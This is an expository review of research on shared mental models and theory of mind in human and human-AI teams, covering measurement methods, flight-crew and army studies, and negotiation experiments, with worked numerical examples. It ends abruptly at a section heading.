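# Shared mental models in teams of humans and AI, and why theory of mind does not guarantee them

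## What it means for teammates to share a picture of the task

A shared mental model is the overlap, or at least the compatibility, between teammates' pictures of their task and of one another. Psychologists took up the idea in the early 1990s to understand how to train teams and why expert crews coordinate so fluently. Researchers have since applied it to human-AI teams, in which at least one person and one AI system have distinct roles and work interdependently towards a common goal. Much of this newer work also concerns theory of mind, the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants or intends, and so predict its behaviour. Theory of mind can help a team arrive at a shared picture, but it is not enough by itself, because a person can know what a colleague believes and still believe the opposite.

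### Mental models and shared mental models

A mental model is an internal picture of how something works, used to explain and predict what it does. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird popularised the term in the early 1980s. Andrews and colleagues (2022), in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, trace the idea back to Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 of "small-scale models" of reality. A mental model leaves most things out and can be wrong. Andrews and colleagues repeat Donald Norman's example of people who press a calculator's clear key many more times than they need to. They do not quite understand what the key does, but they still get their sums right.

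Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse extended the idea to teams in 1993. They hypothesized that people with similar models of the task and of each other can predict what their teammates will need and act before anyone asks. For example, if two people carrying a sofa down a staircase both expect to stand it on end at the landing, neither has to say so. Lim and Klein (2006) point out that this matters most in urgent or unfamiliar situations with high stakes, where team members have to rely on what they already know to predict each other's moves.

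Cannon-Bowers and colleagues proposed that members of an effective team share four models. For two people moving a sofa, the equipment model covers the tools and how they work, including the sofa's weight and the strap that slips. The task model covers the procedure and what might go wrong, such as the tight turn at the landing. The team model covers what teammates know, what they are good at and how they tend to behave, including that one of the two has a bad back. The interaction model covers roles and communication, such as who walks backwards and who calls out the steps. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, turns these models into questions for a team that includes an AI system: what the goal is, how the AI works, what the human and the AI are each good at, and who does what. Many later researchers use only two categories, task and team.

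### Theory of mind and common ground

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced theory of mind in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, a study in which they showed an adult chimpanzee videotapes of a human actor struggling with problems. They defined having a theory of mind as imputing mental states to oneself and to others. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferred states can be used to predict behaviour. People make such inferences routinely, as when someone sees a flatmate at the front door patting their coat pockets and calls out that the keys are in the kitchen.

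The usual test of theory of mind uses a false belief. Bloom and German (2000) explain that a true belief would not work, because if the chocolate really is in the basket, an observer can predict that someone will look there just from knowing where it is, without considering what that person believes. In the standard version, from Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith's (1985) *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Ann moves it. The child watching has to say where Sally will look. Leslie (1994) reports that children can do this by about the age of four, and that they do it by attributing a false belief to Sally.

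A child who passes the Sally-Anne test knows where the marble is and also knows that Sally thinks it is somewhere else. So in this classic demonstration of theory of mind, the child correctly infers a belief without sharing it.

Common ground is what partners both believe and know that they both believe. Suppose two friends who meet every Friday at the same café have each separately read that it will be closed this week. Both may still turn up, because neither knows that the other has read the news and neither wants to leave the other waiting. One message and one reply would put the closure into their common ground. Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Is a Process*, describe this as mutual acceptance, in which speaker and listener each show that the meaning has got across. Linguists call the process of reaching it grounding, and the effort it takes depends on what is at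 stake, so a nod may be enough in small talk but not when two people are defusing a bomb.

### Five things that are easy to confuse

Take two teammates, A and B, and some facts that matter to their work. Five different statements might hold of them:

1. A's beliefs are true.
2. B's beliefs are true.
3. A and B agree.
4. A knows what B believes.
5. A and B both know that they agree.

Researchers call the truth of a teammate's beliefs accuracy, and the agreement between teammates' beliefs similarity. Two teammates who are right about everything must agree, but they can also agree and both be wrong. A feeling of agreement is not enough for common ground, because teammates can feel strongly that they agree while believing quite different things. Team researchers measure that feeling separately, as "perceived mutual understanding".

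Theory of mind provides only the fourth item, A's knowledge of what B believes. Blaha and colleagues warn against treating skill at this as a proxy for shared understanding, a mistake that does occur in the literature. *A Framework for Developing and Using Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Teams* (Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams, 2017) proposed a way for robots to keep a detailed record of their human teammates' goals, beliefs and workload. Andrews and colleagues object that the framework has no step for comparing this record with what the human knows. Without that comparison, nobody could tell whether the robot and its partner share a model.

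### Ten facts about a concert hall

A and B are getting a school hall ready for a concert. Ten yes-or-no facts matter, such as whether the piano has arrived, whether the side door is locked, and whether the microphones have fresh batteries. A is right about eight of them and B about six. They have no errors in common, so they disagree on the six facts that one of them has wrong and agree on the four that both have right.

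| What happens | Facts they agree on | A is right on | B is right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| A predicts all ten of B's beliefs correctly | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| B copies A | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| A copies B | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| They check the six disputed facts | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A's theory of mind is perfect, but it changes none of the numbers. A can use it to list the six facts worth checking, but not to determine who is wrong about each. To A, B seems mistaken about all six, but B is wrong about four and A is wrong about the other two. If A "corrects" B on all six, B gains four right answers and loses two.

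One teammate can reach full agreement with another by copying, without any theory of mind. If B copied A's list from the wall while A was out of the room, they would agree on everything, but A would still believe they differed on six points.

Checking works so well here because the two have no errors in common. In general, if A is wrong on *a* facts, B is wrong on *b*, and they share *c* of those errors, then they disagree on *a* + *b* − 2*c* facts, and checking every disagreement leaves *c* errors uncorrected. If A's two mistakes had been among B's four, the pair would have started out agreeing on eight facts, twice as many as before, and would have looked like the better team. After checking their two disputed facts, they would have agreed on all ten, but both would still have been wrong about two.

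### From inference to sharing

A's knowledge of B's beliefs helps the team only if A notices when a difference between their beliefs matters. Some differences do far more harm than others. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021) give an example from medical teams in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*. If two people each believe that the other is responsible for a critical task, nobody does it. If each believes the task is their own, both take it on. The pair disagree about a single fact in either case, but a patient is likely to be hurt only when nobody does the task.

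Blaha and colleagues cite studies in which adults who were capable of theory of mind rarely used it in real interactions. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 test in which GPT-4, now an old model, had trouble applying theory of mind. It answered about 90% of theory-of-mind questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to about 50% when it had to predict behaviour and about 15% when it had to judge behaviour.

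Then A has to speak, and B has to understand. A says, "The side door's done," meaning it is locked, but B thinks it is open for the audience. Blaha and colleagues distinguish a non-understanding, in which the listener notices that something has gone wrong and asks, from a misunderstanding, in which the listener doesn't notice, at least not right away, and the conversation continues. A misunderstanding can leave the pair worse off than if A had said nothing, because A now believes the matter is settled.

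Finally, someone has to update their beliefs, and keep doing so as the work moves on. One teammate may not trust another enough to change a belief, or the two may agree at noon on a list that is out of date by three. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, addresses this second problem in projects where people and AI agents take turns over days or weeks. Goals and plans stay in the files while their significance changes, so everyone can read the same document and still lack a common basis for acting on it. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues, which found that context files, written background that an agent reads before it starts work, made agents more expensive to run and did not generally improve their success.

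### What a mental model could be in a machine

All this assumes that an AI system has beliefs to compare. Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen proposed a definition in 2010 that avoids the problem by treating people and software alike. *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance* (Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues, 2011) restates it. The definition starts with a set of questions, *Q*, that matter for the team's purpose. A group of agents shares a model *M* to the extent θ if each agent has its own model that covers the same questions as *M* and whose answers match those of *M* at least to the extent θ.

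In the concert hall example, suppose *M* is A's picture and we count matching answers. A matches *M* on all ten questions and B on four, so they share it to the extent 0.4. The definition applies whether the answers come from neurons or code. The answers don't have to be correct, so two agents with the same wrong answers share a model completely.

Andrews and colleagues similarly count as a model any expectation about the world or about teammates that can lead a system to act usefully in advance. By that standard, almost every AI system has a task model, because some part of it represents the work. Team models are rarer, because a program built for one job generally makes no inferences about the person using it. They also distinguish a model from a passing estimate. If software infers that B thinks the door is locked, that inference is an estimate of B's current state, while the software's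 model of B is the set of rules that produced the inference and will produce the next one.

In 2022 they wrote that an AI system could not easily fill in a questionnaire, and that no study had measured the mental models of both the human and the AI members of a team. Language models have since solved the questionnaire problem, because they can answer written questions. But their answers may not match what they go on to do, as GPT-4's scores suggest.

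Yin and colleagues think it is misleading to credit an AI system with a mental model or a theory of mind, because the evidence shows only that the system predicts behaviour. A child learns about other minds by hiding things and playing peekaboo, whereas a language model has learned to reproduce patterns in a vast amount of human talk about beliefs and desires. They cite planning problems on which language models did far worse once researchers had disguised the familiar names, though that evidence comes from models of 2024 or earlier. They also do not accept internal representations of other agents' beliefs as proof, since nobody concludes from face-selective neurons that a patch of human brain experiences faces.

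Animal psychologists have had this argument about chimpanzees. Povinelli and Vonk suggest in *Chimpanzee minds* that a chimpanzee could form a general category of "threat display", learn what tends to follow one, and adjust its own behaviour without any notion that the other animal is angry.

The study of teamwork does not need to settle this argument or take a view on whether B has an inner life, because an observer can test all five statements about A and B on behaviour alone. The observer can put the ten questions to each of them, or watch what they do, and compare the results with the facts and with each other. The observer can also ask A to predict B's answers, and ask each of them which answers they have in common. Lindley and colleagues take this approach, using "understands" to refer to the representations an agent keeps and the actions it produces. The objection still has some force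 as a warning about evidence. A system that has learned surface patterns may pass ten questions at a desk and fail the eleventh in the hall, so the tests need to resemble the work.

Yin and colleagues want researchers to stop testing AI systems in isolation and to study mutual theory of mind, in which human and AI each model the other, including what the other believes about them. Wang and Goel's 2022 version of the concept has three elements: each side's perceptions of the other, the feedback that revises them, and the way both sides shape the process. Ashktorab, Bouneffouf and colleagues set a stricter standard in *Bridging the Gap*. Both parties need explicit models of each other's knowledge, skills, beliefs and goals, including second-order perceptions (what A thinks B thinks of A), and each must be able to see and revise the other's model.

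Mutual theory of mind would make many misunderstandings easier to catch. An AI assistant that knows its user overestimates its arithmetic can warn the user before they rely on it. But mutual theory of mind is still knowledge about beliefs, and two parties can fully understand each other's beliefs and still disagree. Two longtime political opponents, for example, may know in detail each other's views and what each thinks of the other's.

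### How much a team needs to share

A and B don't need to agree on everything about the concert. Jonker and colleagues remark that a fire fighter at an accident does not need the details of the injuries that the ambulance crew is treating. Both do need to know which road is clear and who goes in first. Specialists need compatible knowledge, meaning that what each expects of the others fits what the others will do. Much of the rest can be known by one person, as long as the team knows who that is. In a team of three, every pair can have a belief in common even if no single belief is common to all three.

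Too much shared knowledge can hurt a team. *Shared mental models and task decomposition* (2022) argues that when a team can divide its task into separate parts, unnecessary overlap in knowledge may overload people with information and lower performance. Harbers, Jonker and van Riemsdijk, in *Context-Sensitive Sharedness Criteria for Teamwork*, also warn of groupthink, where members avoid conflict by no longer examining alternatives. They suggest that designers specify how much knowledge a team should share, of what kind, and among whom. A leader may need a lot of knowledge in common with every member, while the members need little in common with each other. A team that expects to lose people might require that at least two or three members know each critical fact.

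Jonker and colleagues build this into their measure by giving each part of the team's model a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose the part about who does what has a weight of 0.7 and contains the four facts A and B agree on, while the part about equipment has a weight of 0.3 and contains the six they dispute. They share all of the first part and none of the second, so their score is 0.7, compared with 0.4 from a plain count.

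The right weights depend on the task, and a small pilot experiment by the same researchers shows that even a small change in the task can shift them. Teams of three simple software agents had to fetch coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver six of them in a set order. In one version of the task some colours occurred twice in the order, and in the other all six were different. Agents could not see their teammates, and saw only the blocks in the room they were in. One team did not communicate, one shared where the blocks were, one shared which block each agent meant to fetch, and one shared both. The team that shared both was the fastest in both versions of the task. Sharing only one kind of information helped modestly when colours were repeated, with both kinds helping about equally, but did not help when all six colours were different. The researchers tentatively suggest that two agents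 who both go after a red block waste less effort if the team will need a second red one later.

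## How shared mental models were measured in flight-simulator crews

To compare people's mental models, researchers first have to get each person's model into written form, whereas the designers of the block-fetching agents knew exactly what each program shared with the others. Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000) did this with two-person crews in a flight simulator in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, and other researchers later used a similar method with soldiers in the jungle.

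### Fifty-six crews

The crews were 56 pairs of undergraduates who flew a series of combat missions on a personal computer. Each student worked alone, using grids to rate how closely the task concepts were related to each other and how closely the team concepts were. The researchers then compared the two students' grids, which gave each crew one similarity score for its task models and another for its team models.

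According to *Evaluating shared mental model measures*, Mathieu's group calculated the score with the quadratic assignment procedure (QAP). QAP computes the ordinary correlation between the matching cells of two grids, which is 1 for the same pattern, 0 for no relation and −1 for opposite patterns. Cells in the same row all involve one concept and so are not independent. QAP therefore tests whether the result could be chance by shuffling the concept labels many times.

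Crews whose members had more similar mental models of the task or the team later coordinated, cooperated and communicated better, and crews that did these things better also performed better. This teamwork fully explained the statistical link between similarity and performance, since similarity did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for teamwork.

That fits the idea that similar models help teammates anticipate each other, but 56 crews are too few to rule out a direct effect. In a sample of this size, a correlation must reach about 0.26 to be statistically significant, so a true correlation of 0.2 would go undetected about two times in three.

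### Getting a mental model onto paper

Lim and Klein (2006) also used relatedness ratings, the method Mathieu and colleagues used, and printed their whole questionnaire in *Team mental models and team performance*. They gave soldiers 14 statements about their work, such as "Team members understand the battlefield situation", and asked how related each pair was, from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). A second list had 14 statements about the team. Each list made 91 pairs, so each soldier made 182 judgements. The researchers chose the statements after asking experienced trainers what mattered, and the soldiers only rated the connections between them.

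Lim and Klein then fed the ratings into Pathfinder, a program that turns them into a network of points, one for each concept, with closely related concepts a short distance apart. Pathfinder links two points directly only if no route through other points is shorter. Suppose the distance from A to B is 1, from B to C is 3, and from A to C is 5. The route through B has a length of 4, so Pathfinder drops the direct link from A to C. To compare two people's networks, Pathfinder divides the number of links they share by the total number of distinct links in the two networks. If one network has four links and the other has only three of those, the similarity is 3/4.

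In card sorting, people sort cards into piles, with one concept on each card. The similarity between two people's mental models is the extent to which they group the same cards together. Concept mapping is harder because people must arrange the concepts in a meaningful order, for example by putting each teammate's actions in the sequence in which they should happen. Lim and Klein decided that this kind of method would be far too demanding for teams of seven or eight soldiers with varied and unpredictable tasks. Rating-scale questionnaires are easier, but they record only how strongly people agree with each statement, not how the statements connect.

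DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, pooled 23 studies to test whether the choice of method matters. It seems to matter for predicting teamwork. The similarity of team members' mental models correlated with teamwork at 0.27 in studies that used relatedness ratings, 0.17 in those that used concept maps or card sorts, and −0.05 in those that used questionnaires. However, these figures rest on only six, three and five studies respectively. The reported 90% confidence interval for relatedness ratings, 0.27 to 0.27, also looks too narrow, because with 271 teams, sampling error alone should add roughly 0.1 on either side. Similarity predicted performance whichever method researchers used.

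The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed, measures situation awareness rather than mental models. Situation awareness is how completely someone knows the facts of the present situation. An experimenter occasionally pauses a simulation and asks people about it, for example how many enemy aircraft are in range and where the nearest one is heading. Situation awareness depends partly on mental models, but it can change from one second to the next, while mental models change slowly. A pilot who understands radar well may still miss a blip. Because the simulator stores the correct answers, researchers can compare two pilots' answers with each other to measure similarity, and with the simulator's data to measure accuracy, without an expert's standard.

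Andrews and colleagues point out that, with all these methods, researchers can measure only what they think to ask about. The questions can also change the mental model they are meant to measure. For example, someone who has just answered a question about how fast a car accelerates may start to treat acceleration as important.

### A crew that agrees and is wrong

For example, four concepts from a flight simulator (climbing, turning, firing and reading the radar) make six pairs. Two crew members, A and B, and an expert each rate every pair from 1 to 7.

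| Pair | A | B | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing and turning | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Climbing and firing | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Climbing and radar | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Turning and firing | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Turning and radar | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Firing and radar | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Each column averages 4. Subtracting 4 from A's ratings leaves 3, 1, −2, 2, −1 and −3, and doing the same for B leaves 2, 1, −1, 3, −2 and −3. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 6 + 1 + 2 + 6 + 2 + 9 = 26. The squared differences in each column add up to 28, so the correlation is 26 / √(28 × 28) = 0.93. By this measure, A and B have an excellent shared mental model.

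The expert's ratings, less 4, are −2, −1, 2, −3, 1 and 3. Multiplying each by A's corresponding figure and adding the products gives −27, so A's correlation with the expert is −27/28, or −0.96. B's correlation with the expert is also −0.96. The expert thinks that climbing, turning and firing all depend on the radar and have little to do with each other. A and B think that the three manoeuvres belong together and that the radar is a side issue. They will probably coordinate well with each other but fail to notice an enemy coming up behind them.

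Pathfinder gives less extreme scores for the same crew. Under a strict setting, which counts the length of a detour as its longest single step, each of the three networks keeps three links. A and B share two of the four distinct links across their networks, so their similarity is 0.5. A and the expert share one of five, so theirs is 0.2. Because a Pathfinder score cannot fall below zero, it cannot show whether a crew's ideas are the opposite of the expert's or merely unrelated to them.

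Pathfinder and QAP usually rank pairs of people in much the same order. Lim and Klein computed both scores for 74 pairs of soldiers, and the scores correlated at 0.88. But one pair scored 0.16 on Pathfinder and −0.10 on QAP.

### Similarity against accuracy

Lim and Klein wanted to know whether agreement or accuracy matters more in real teams. They studied 71 Singapore Army combat teams of new conscripts, whom the army had assigned at random. Ten weeks after the teams formed, the soldiers filled in their ratings, and three army captains filled in their own as the standard for accuracy. Three weeks later, each team spent a day on a jungle course with six tasks, including laying an ambush and evacuating injured comrades, while assessors scored how well and how efficiently the team performed.

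The similarity of a team's task models correlated with its performance at 0.29, and their accuracy at 0.42. For team models, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.23. However, in a regression that included both measures of the task model and allowed for differences between the three battalions, similarity had the larger standardised coefficient, 0.32 against 0.19. The two measures correlated with each other at 0.57, so it is hard to tell which of them accounted for the differences in performance.

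Lim and Klein had also expected agreement to help more when the models were accurate, and were surprised to find no sign of it. This may be because teammates rarely agreed closely. On average, two soldiers in the same team shared only about 20% of their Pathfinder links, and most teams were within four points of that figure. The three captains averaged 71% with each other on the task. Hardly any team can have resembled A and B, so the study had little chance of showing what happens when a team agrees closely on an inaccurate model.

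Other studies from the period had mixed results. Lim and Klein report that Marks and colleagues (2000) found a positive relationship between accuracy and performance, while Webber and colleagues (2000) found no significant one. Edwards, Day, Arthur and Bell (2006) found that accuracy predicted performance better than similarity did in two-person teams. Mathieu's group studied the question again in 2005, comparing teammates' models with those of several experts, whose models differed from one another. The quality of a crew's models alone did not predict performance, but crews did best when they shared high-quality team models.

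The largest body of evidence is a second meta-analysis from 2010, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, which combined 65 studies covering 3,738 teams. They corrected the correlations for the unreliability of the measures, which made them somewhat larger than the raw ones.

| Measure | Studies | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Team cognition of every kind | 60 | 0.38 |
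| Similarity of mental models | 28 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy of mental models | 15 | 0.34 |
| Knowing who knows what | 26 | 0.44 |

The gap between the correlations of similarity and accuracy with performance is well within the margin of error. A correlation of 0.30 means that similarity accounts for about 9% of the variance in performance between teams. That correlation is an average, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimate that the true value lies between 0.05 and 0.54 in most settings, so similarity may hardly matter in some kinds of team.

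The last row covers transactive memory, in which members hold different knowledge and know whom to ask for it. It has the strongest relationship with performance, which supports the view that specialists do not all need to know the same things. Transactive memory also correlates more strongly than similarity with objective measures of performance, such as the number of targets destroyed (0.42 versus 0.25). Objective measures matter because members often report on their own team in these studies, and those who think well of their team may rate both its knowledge and its results highly. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) repeat the conclusion that shared cognition is a key determinant of how teams function, citing the 2010 work in support.

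### Does sharing a model cause better teamwork?

Almost all of this evidence is correlational and has other possible explanations. Able people may perform well anyway, and agree with each other because they have learned the task properly. Good teamwork may also produce similar models, since people who talk and plan together come to see things the same way. In both the crew experiment and the army study, the ratings came before the performance, so the performance cannot have caused them. But the soldiers had already trained together for ten weeks, so earlier teamwork may have shaped their ratings, and a team that was good in week ten was probably still good in week thirteen.

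DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus compared experiments with other studies and found nearly identical correlations between performance and these measures of similarity and accuracy, 0.31 and 0.32. This is weaker evidence of a causal effect than it may seem, because an experiment can change something other than the models themselves. Marks and colleagues, for example, studied leaders' briefings and team training, and later cross-training, in which members learn each other's jobs. Such training could make teammates' models more similar, but it could also make people more skilled or more confident. To isolate the effect of sharing, an experimenter would have to make two people's models more similar without making either more accurate, which is hard to do with people but easier when one teammate is a program.

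### Giving an AI teammate a model, or measuring one

In *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams*, Walsh and Feigh (2023) varied both the people's mental models and the AI's. People made decisions on a map with help from an AI built for the experiment. Some received full instructions about the task and how the AI worked, some had an accurate picture of the AI but an incomplete one of the task, and some had an incomplete picture of both. A quiz checked what they had learned. One version of the AI maximised the team's score and another maximised its own score. Walsh and Feigh treat only the first version as having a model of the user.

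In preliminary results, people with an incomplete picture of the task scored 12.8% lower than fully informed people, and those with an incomplete picture of both the task and the AI scored 22.2% lower. The AI that worked for the team raised scores by about 5%, which could have been chance, but it did save people around eight seconds and five clicks. When the AI worked only for itself, people who understood it could make up the difference, but doing so took more time and effort.

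This is better causal evidence than a correlation, but it is not quite evidence about the effect of sharing a mental model. People who knew less about the task had models that were both less accurate and less like the AI's, and either difference could have lowered their scores. The two versions of the AI also had different goals, which is a strange way to vary what a teammate knows, because an AI could understand its user perfectly and still maximise its own score.

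In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) gave each participant two AI agents to help place food and a generator in a city after a storm. One agent recommended a spot for the food and the other a spot for the generator, and each supplied a map of flooding and no-go areas. In one condition, the agents had compatible models and always produced the same map. In the other, their maps could conflict. Participants who learned in advance about such conflicts and how they affected the maps made better decisions over time than those who did not, without slowing down. They also judged more accurately which agent was more competent when the two conflicted.

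The compatible agents are a lot like A and B. Their maps matched on all 12 tasks and were wrong on six of them. The incompatible agents also produced a wrong map on six tasks, but they alternated in which one was wrong, so a person who saw two different maps at least knew that one of them needed checking.

Neither study had to measure the AI's model, because the researchers had built it in. With a language model, researchers would have to measure its picture of the task, because nobody wrote it down. Relatedness ratings are the easiest of the older methods to adapt. A language model can rate the same 91 pairs as its human partner, and researchers can compare the two grids with QAP or Pathfinder, just as they would for two people. Card sorts and concept maps also work in text. As with any written test of a language model, researchers need to check a good score against what the system does.

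SAGAT is harder to use with a language model. It works on people partly because they have to answer from memory. A language model often has a record of the whole task in its input and can look the answer up, so a correct answer doesn't show whether it would have used the fact unprompted. But an experimenter can copy the system at the moment of the freeze, which is impossible with a pilot, and question the copy so that the questions don't influence how the original continues.

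Researchers can also infer a mental model from behaviour, without asking questions. In an earlier experiment, Walsh and Feigh used records of people's behaviour to classify them as analytic or heuristic decision makers (heuristic ones take shortcuts), with an error rate of about 8% on a map of Chicago and 19% on one of Houston. The same approach works on an AI's log of actions, but eye tracking, another common source of behavioural data, has no obvious equivalent in a system that only reads text. Questionnaires about how well teammates feel they understand each other are the hardest to adapt to AI, because it is unclear what an AI's answers would measure. Some researchers count discrepancies in a team's dialogue instead. Others argue that team cognition lies in the interaction itself. If so, comparing two grids would miss it.

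## Negotiators who miss the interests they have in common

The two students in a flight-simulator crew wanted the same result, so neither had a reason to hide anything. Negotiators want partly different things and may have good reason to hide information. Yet they often want the same thing on some point without knowing it. Researchers call such a point a compatible issue. It is a good test of whether one side has worked out what the other wants, because both gain by noticing it and neither has to give anything up.

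Mental models are also easier to check in these experiments than in a cockpit, because the researchers usually give each side its preferences as a private table of points. They can then compare a negotiator's beliefs about the other side with that side's actual table.

### A bread contract

Suppose A runs a bakery and B runs a café that wants to buy A's bread. A wants to deliver late in the morning and B wants the bread early, but the delivery time matters much more to A, whose only van is busy at dawn. A wants payment on delivery and B wants to pay at the end of the month, but the payment date matters much more to B. Both want the contract to last a full year, though neither has said so.

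| Issue | Worth up to, for A | Worth up to, for B | Halfway: A / B | Trade: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Delivery time | 400 | 100 | 200 / 50 | 400 / 0 |
| 2. Payment date | 100 | 400 | 50 / 200 | 0 / 400 |
| 3. Length of contract | 200 | 200 | 100 / 100 | 200 / 200 |
| Total | 700 | 700 | 350 / 350 | 600 / 600 |

If the two sides meet halfway, they agree on mid-morning delivery, payment after two weeks and a six-month contract. This looks fair, and each side gets 350 points. If B instead accepts late delivery in return for the later payment date, and they sign for a year, each side gets 600. The trade adds 150 of the extra 250 points, and the longer contract adds the other 100.

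To find the better deal, A has to know that it would rather win on delivery than on payment, and it needs some idea of B's priorities. A also has to understand the structure of the bargain, namely that A and B can trade one issue against another and may not disagree about every issue. A baker who knew both columns of points by heart could still end up with 350 points by settling the delivery time, then the payment date, then the contract, and splitting the difference each time.

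### The fixed pie

Suppose A assumes that B wants the opposite of whatever A wants, and just as strongly. In A's mind, B's table is a copy of A's own with the directions reversed, so B would get 400 points for early delivery, 100 for late payment and 200 for a short contract. If that were true, B would lose a point for every point A gained. Every deal would be worth 700 points in total, so no deal could be better for both of them than another.

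Negotiation researchers call this the fixed-pie or fixed-sum assumption. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found in two studies that most people start out with it. Many correct it as they talk, mostly within the first few minutes, and those who corrected it early earned more than those who took longer. *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, also by Thompson and Hastie, reports that the assumption shows up in numerical estimates of the other side's points, in rating scales, and in what negotiators say when asked to think aloud.

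Negotiators can also wrongly assume that they disagree on an issue when both sides want the same thing. Bazerman (2003), in *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, gives the example of a company that wants better-trained staff so that it can move them between jobs, and employees who want more training for job security. An employee who expects management to resist may ask for less training than both sides want. In a simulation by Leigh Thompson, both sides wanted the same outcome on two of the eight issues, but 39% of pairs failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of the two. Even the pairs that did agree on it often thought they had beaten the other side on that issue.

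Thompson and Hastie found that the two mistakes appear to be unrelated. A baker who discovers the trade between delivery and payment might still sign for six months instead of a year.

*Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments and found that agreements that waste a shared interest are pervasive. It also found that people sometimes settle for less even when they realise their interests are compatible. Knowing what the other side wants is therefore not always enough to reach an agreement that is better for both.

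People can also reject a good proposal because of who made it. Bazerman describes a 1990 study in which Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked people to judge an arms-reduction proposal. When the researchers correctly attributed it to Gorbachev, 56% of respondents thought it dramatically favoured the Soviet Union and 16% thought it favoured the United States. When the researchers implied that Reagan had proposed the same terms, both figures were 27%. Similarly, if A proposes the 600-point deal, B may suspect that something is wrong with it because it came from A.

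### Do successful negotiators think alike?

Van Boven and Thompson (2003), in *A Look into the Mind of the Negotiator*, measured mental models as networks of associated concepts, as Lim and Klein did with soldiers. Negotiators who reached the best possible settlement understood the payoff structure, and how trading and exchanging information work, better than other negotiators did. Their mental models were also more similar to their partners'.

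As with the flight crews and the soldiers, partners may think alike simply because both have understood the task, so this result may not support sharing. The training results are more useful. Practice was more likely than instruction to produce mental models like those of the successful negotiators. After ten weeks of practice, people's models were similar to those of novices who had reached optimal settlements, but more abstract.

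Having more than one person on a side also helps. Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996) found in *Team negotiation* that when at least one party was a team, the two sides exchanged more information, judged each other's interests more accurately and discovered more compatible interests. Teams of friends judged the other side's interests less accurately and reached worse agreements than teams of people who were not friends.

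### Thinking about the other side, or feeling for them

The most direct human evidence on theory of mind in bargaining comes from experiments with MBA students. In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008) compared perspective-taking (thinking about what the other person thinks and wants) with empathy (which they define as an emotional response to that person).

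Pairs of people negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The most the buyer could pay was less than the least the seller could accept, so no price alone would work. But the seller was raising money for a sailing trip and would need a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers to run the station. A lower price plus a future job would suit both, but the pair had to find that deal themselves.

In the first study, 24 of 35 pairs succeeded. Pairs who scored higher on perspective-taking in a personality questionnaire a week later had been more likely to succeed, while empathy made no significant difference. When the researchers looked at buyers and sellers separately, only the buyer's perspective-taking score mattered. The buyer had to draw something personal out of the seller and recognize its value.

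In the second study, Galinsky and colleagues told some of the 76 buyers to imagine the seller's thoughts, interests and purposes, some to imagine the seller's feelings, and the rest to concentrate on their own role.

| Instruction to the buyer | Pairs that found the deal | Seller's satisfaction with treatment (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Own role only | 9 of 23 (39%) | 5.0 |
| Imagine the seller's feelings | 15 of 28 (54%) | 6.3 |
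| Imagine the seller's thoughts | 19 of 25 (76%) | 5.7 |

The difference between the first and last rows is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between imagining feelings and imagining thoughts is not. The sellers liked the empathetic buyers best, so a pleasant conversation may be a poor measure of how well someone negotiated. The researchers counted deals but did not check what the buyers believed, so the instruction may have worked just by getting buyers to ask better questions.

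A third study used a job negotiation with eight issues, including two on which the recruiter and the candidate wanted the same outcome. For example, both wanted the candidate to work in San Francisco. Perspective-taking again helped negotiators increase the total profit and take a larger share of it, whereas empathy sometimes reduced their own profit.

### I think that you think

Researchers count theory of mind in orders. A zero-order negotiator tracks which offers succeed without thinking about the other side's mind. A first-order negotiator thinks, "B wants to pay late." A second-order negotiator thinks, "B thinks that I want early payment," and can act to change that belief. If A knows that B will read its first offer as a clue, A can open by demanding late delivery and conceding the payment date completely. B then learns what A cares about without A explaining it.

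De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij studied these orders of theory of mind with software agents playing Colored Trails, a board game in which players need chips of particular colours to cross coloured squares towards a goal. Two players take turns offering trades, and neither knows the other's goal. First-order theory of mind helped the agents only a little, but second-order theory of mind helped them a lot because they could think about how their own offers would communicate their interests. The researchers also had people negotiate with the agents, and found that people used second-order theory of mind when the agent they faced could use it too.

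*A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) cites work by de Weerd and colleagues in which higher orders of theory of mind helped in unpredictable negotiations and did harm in simpler ones. Gurney argues that higher orders do not always help because the reasoning takes computation and because stopping at the wrong level can lead to a false conclusion. For example, if B sincerely asks to pay at the end of the month and A decides this is a bluff, A would have done better by reasoning at fewer levels.

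### 160 polite negotiations

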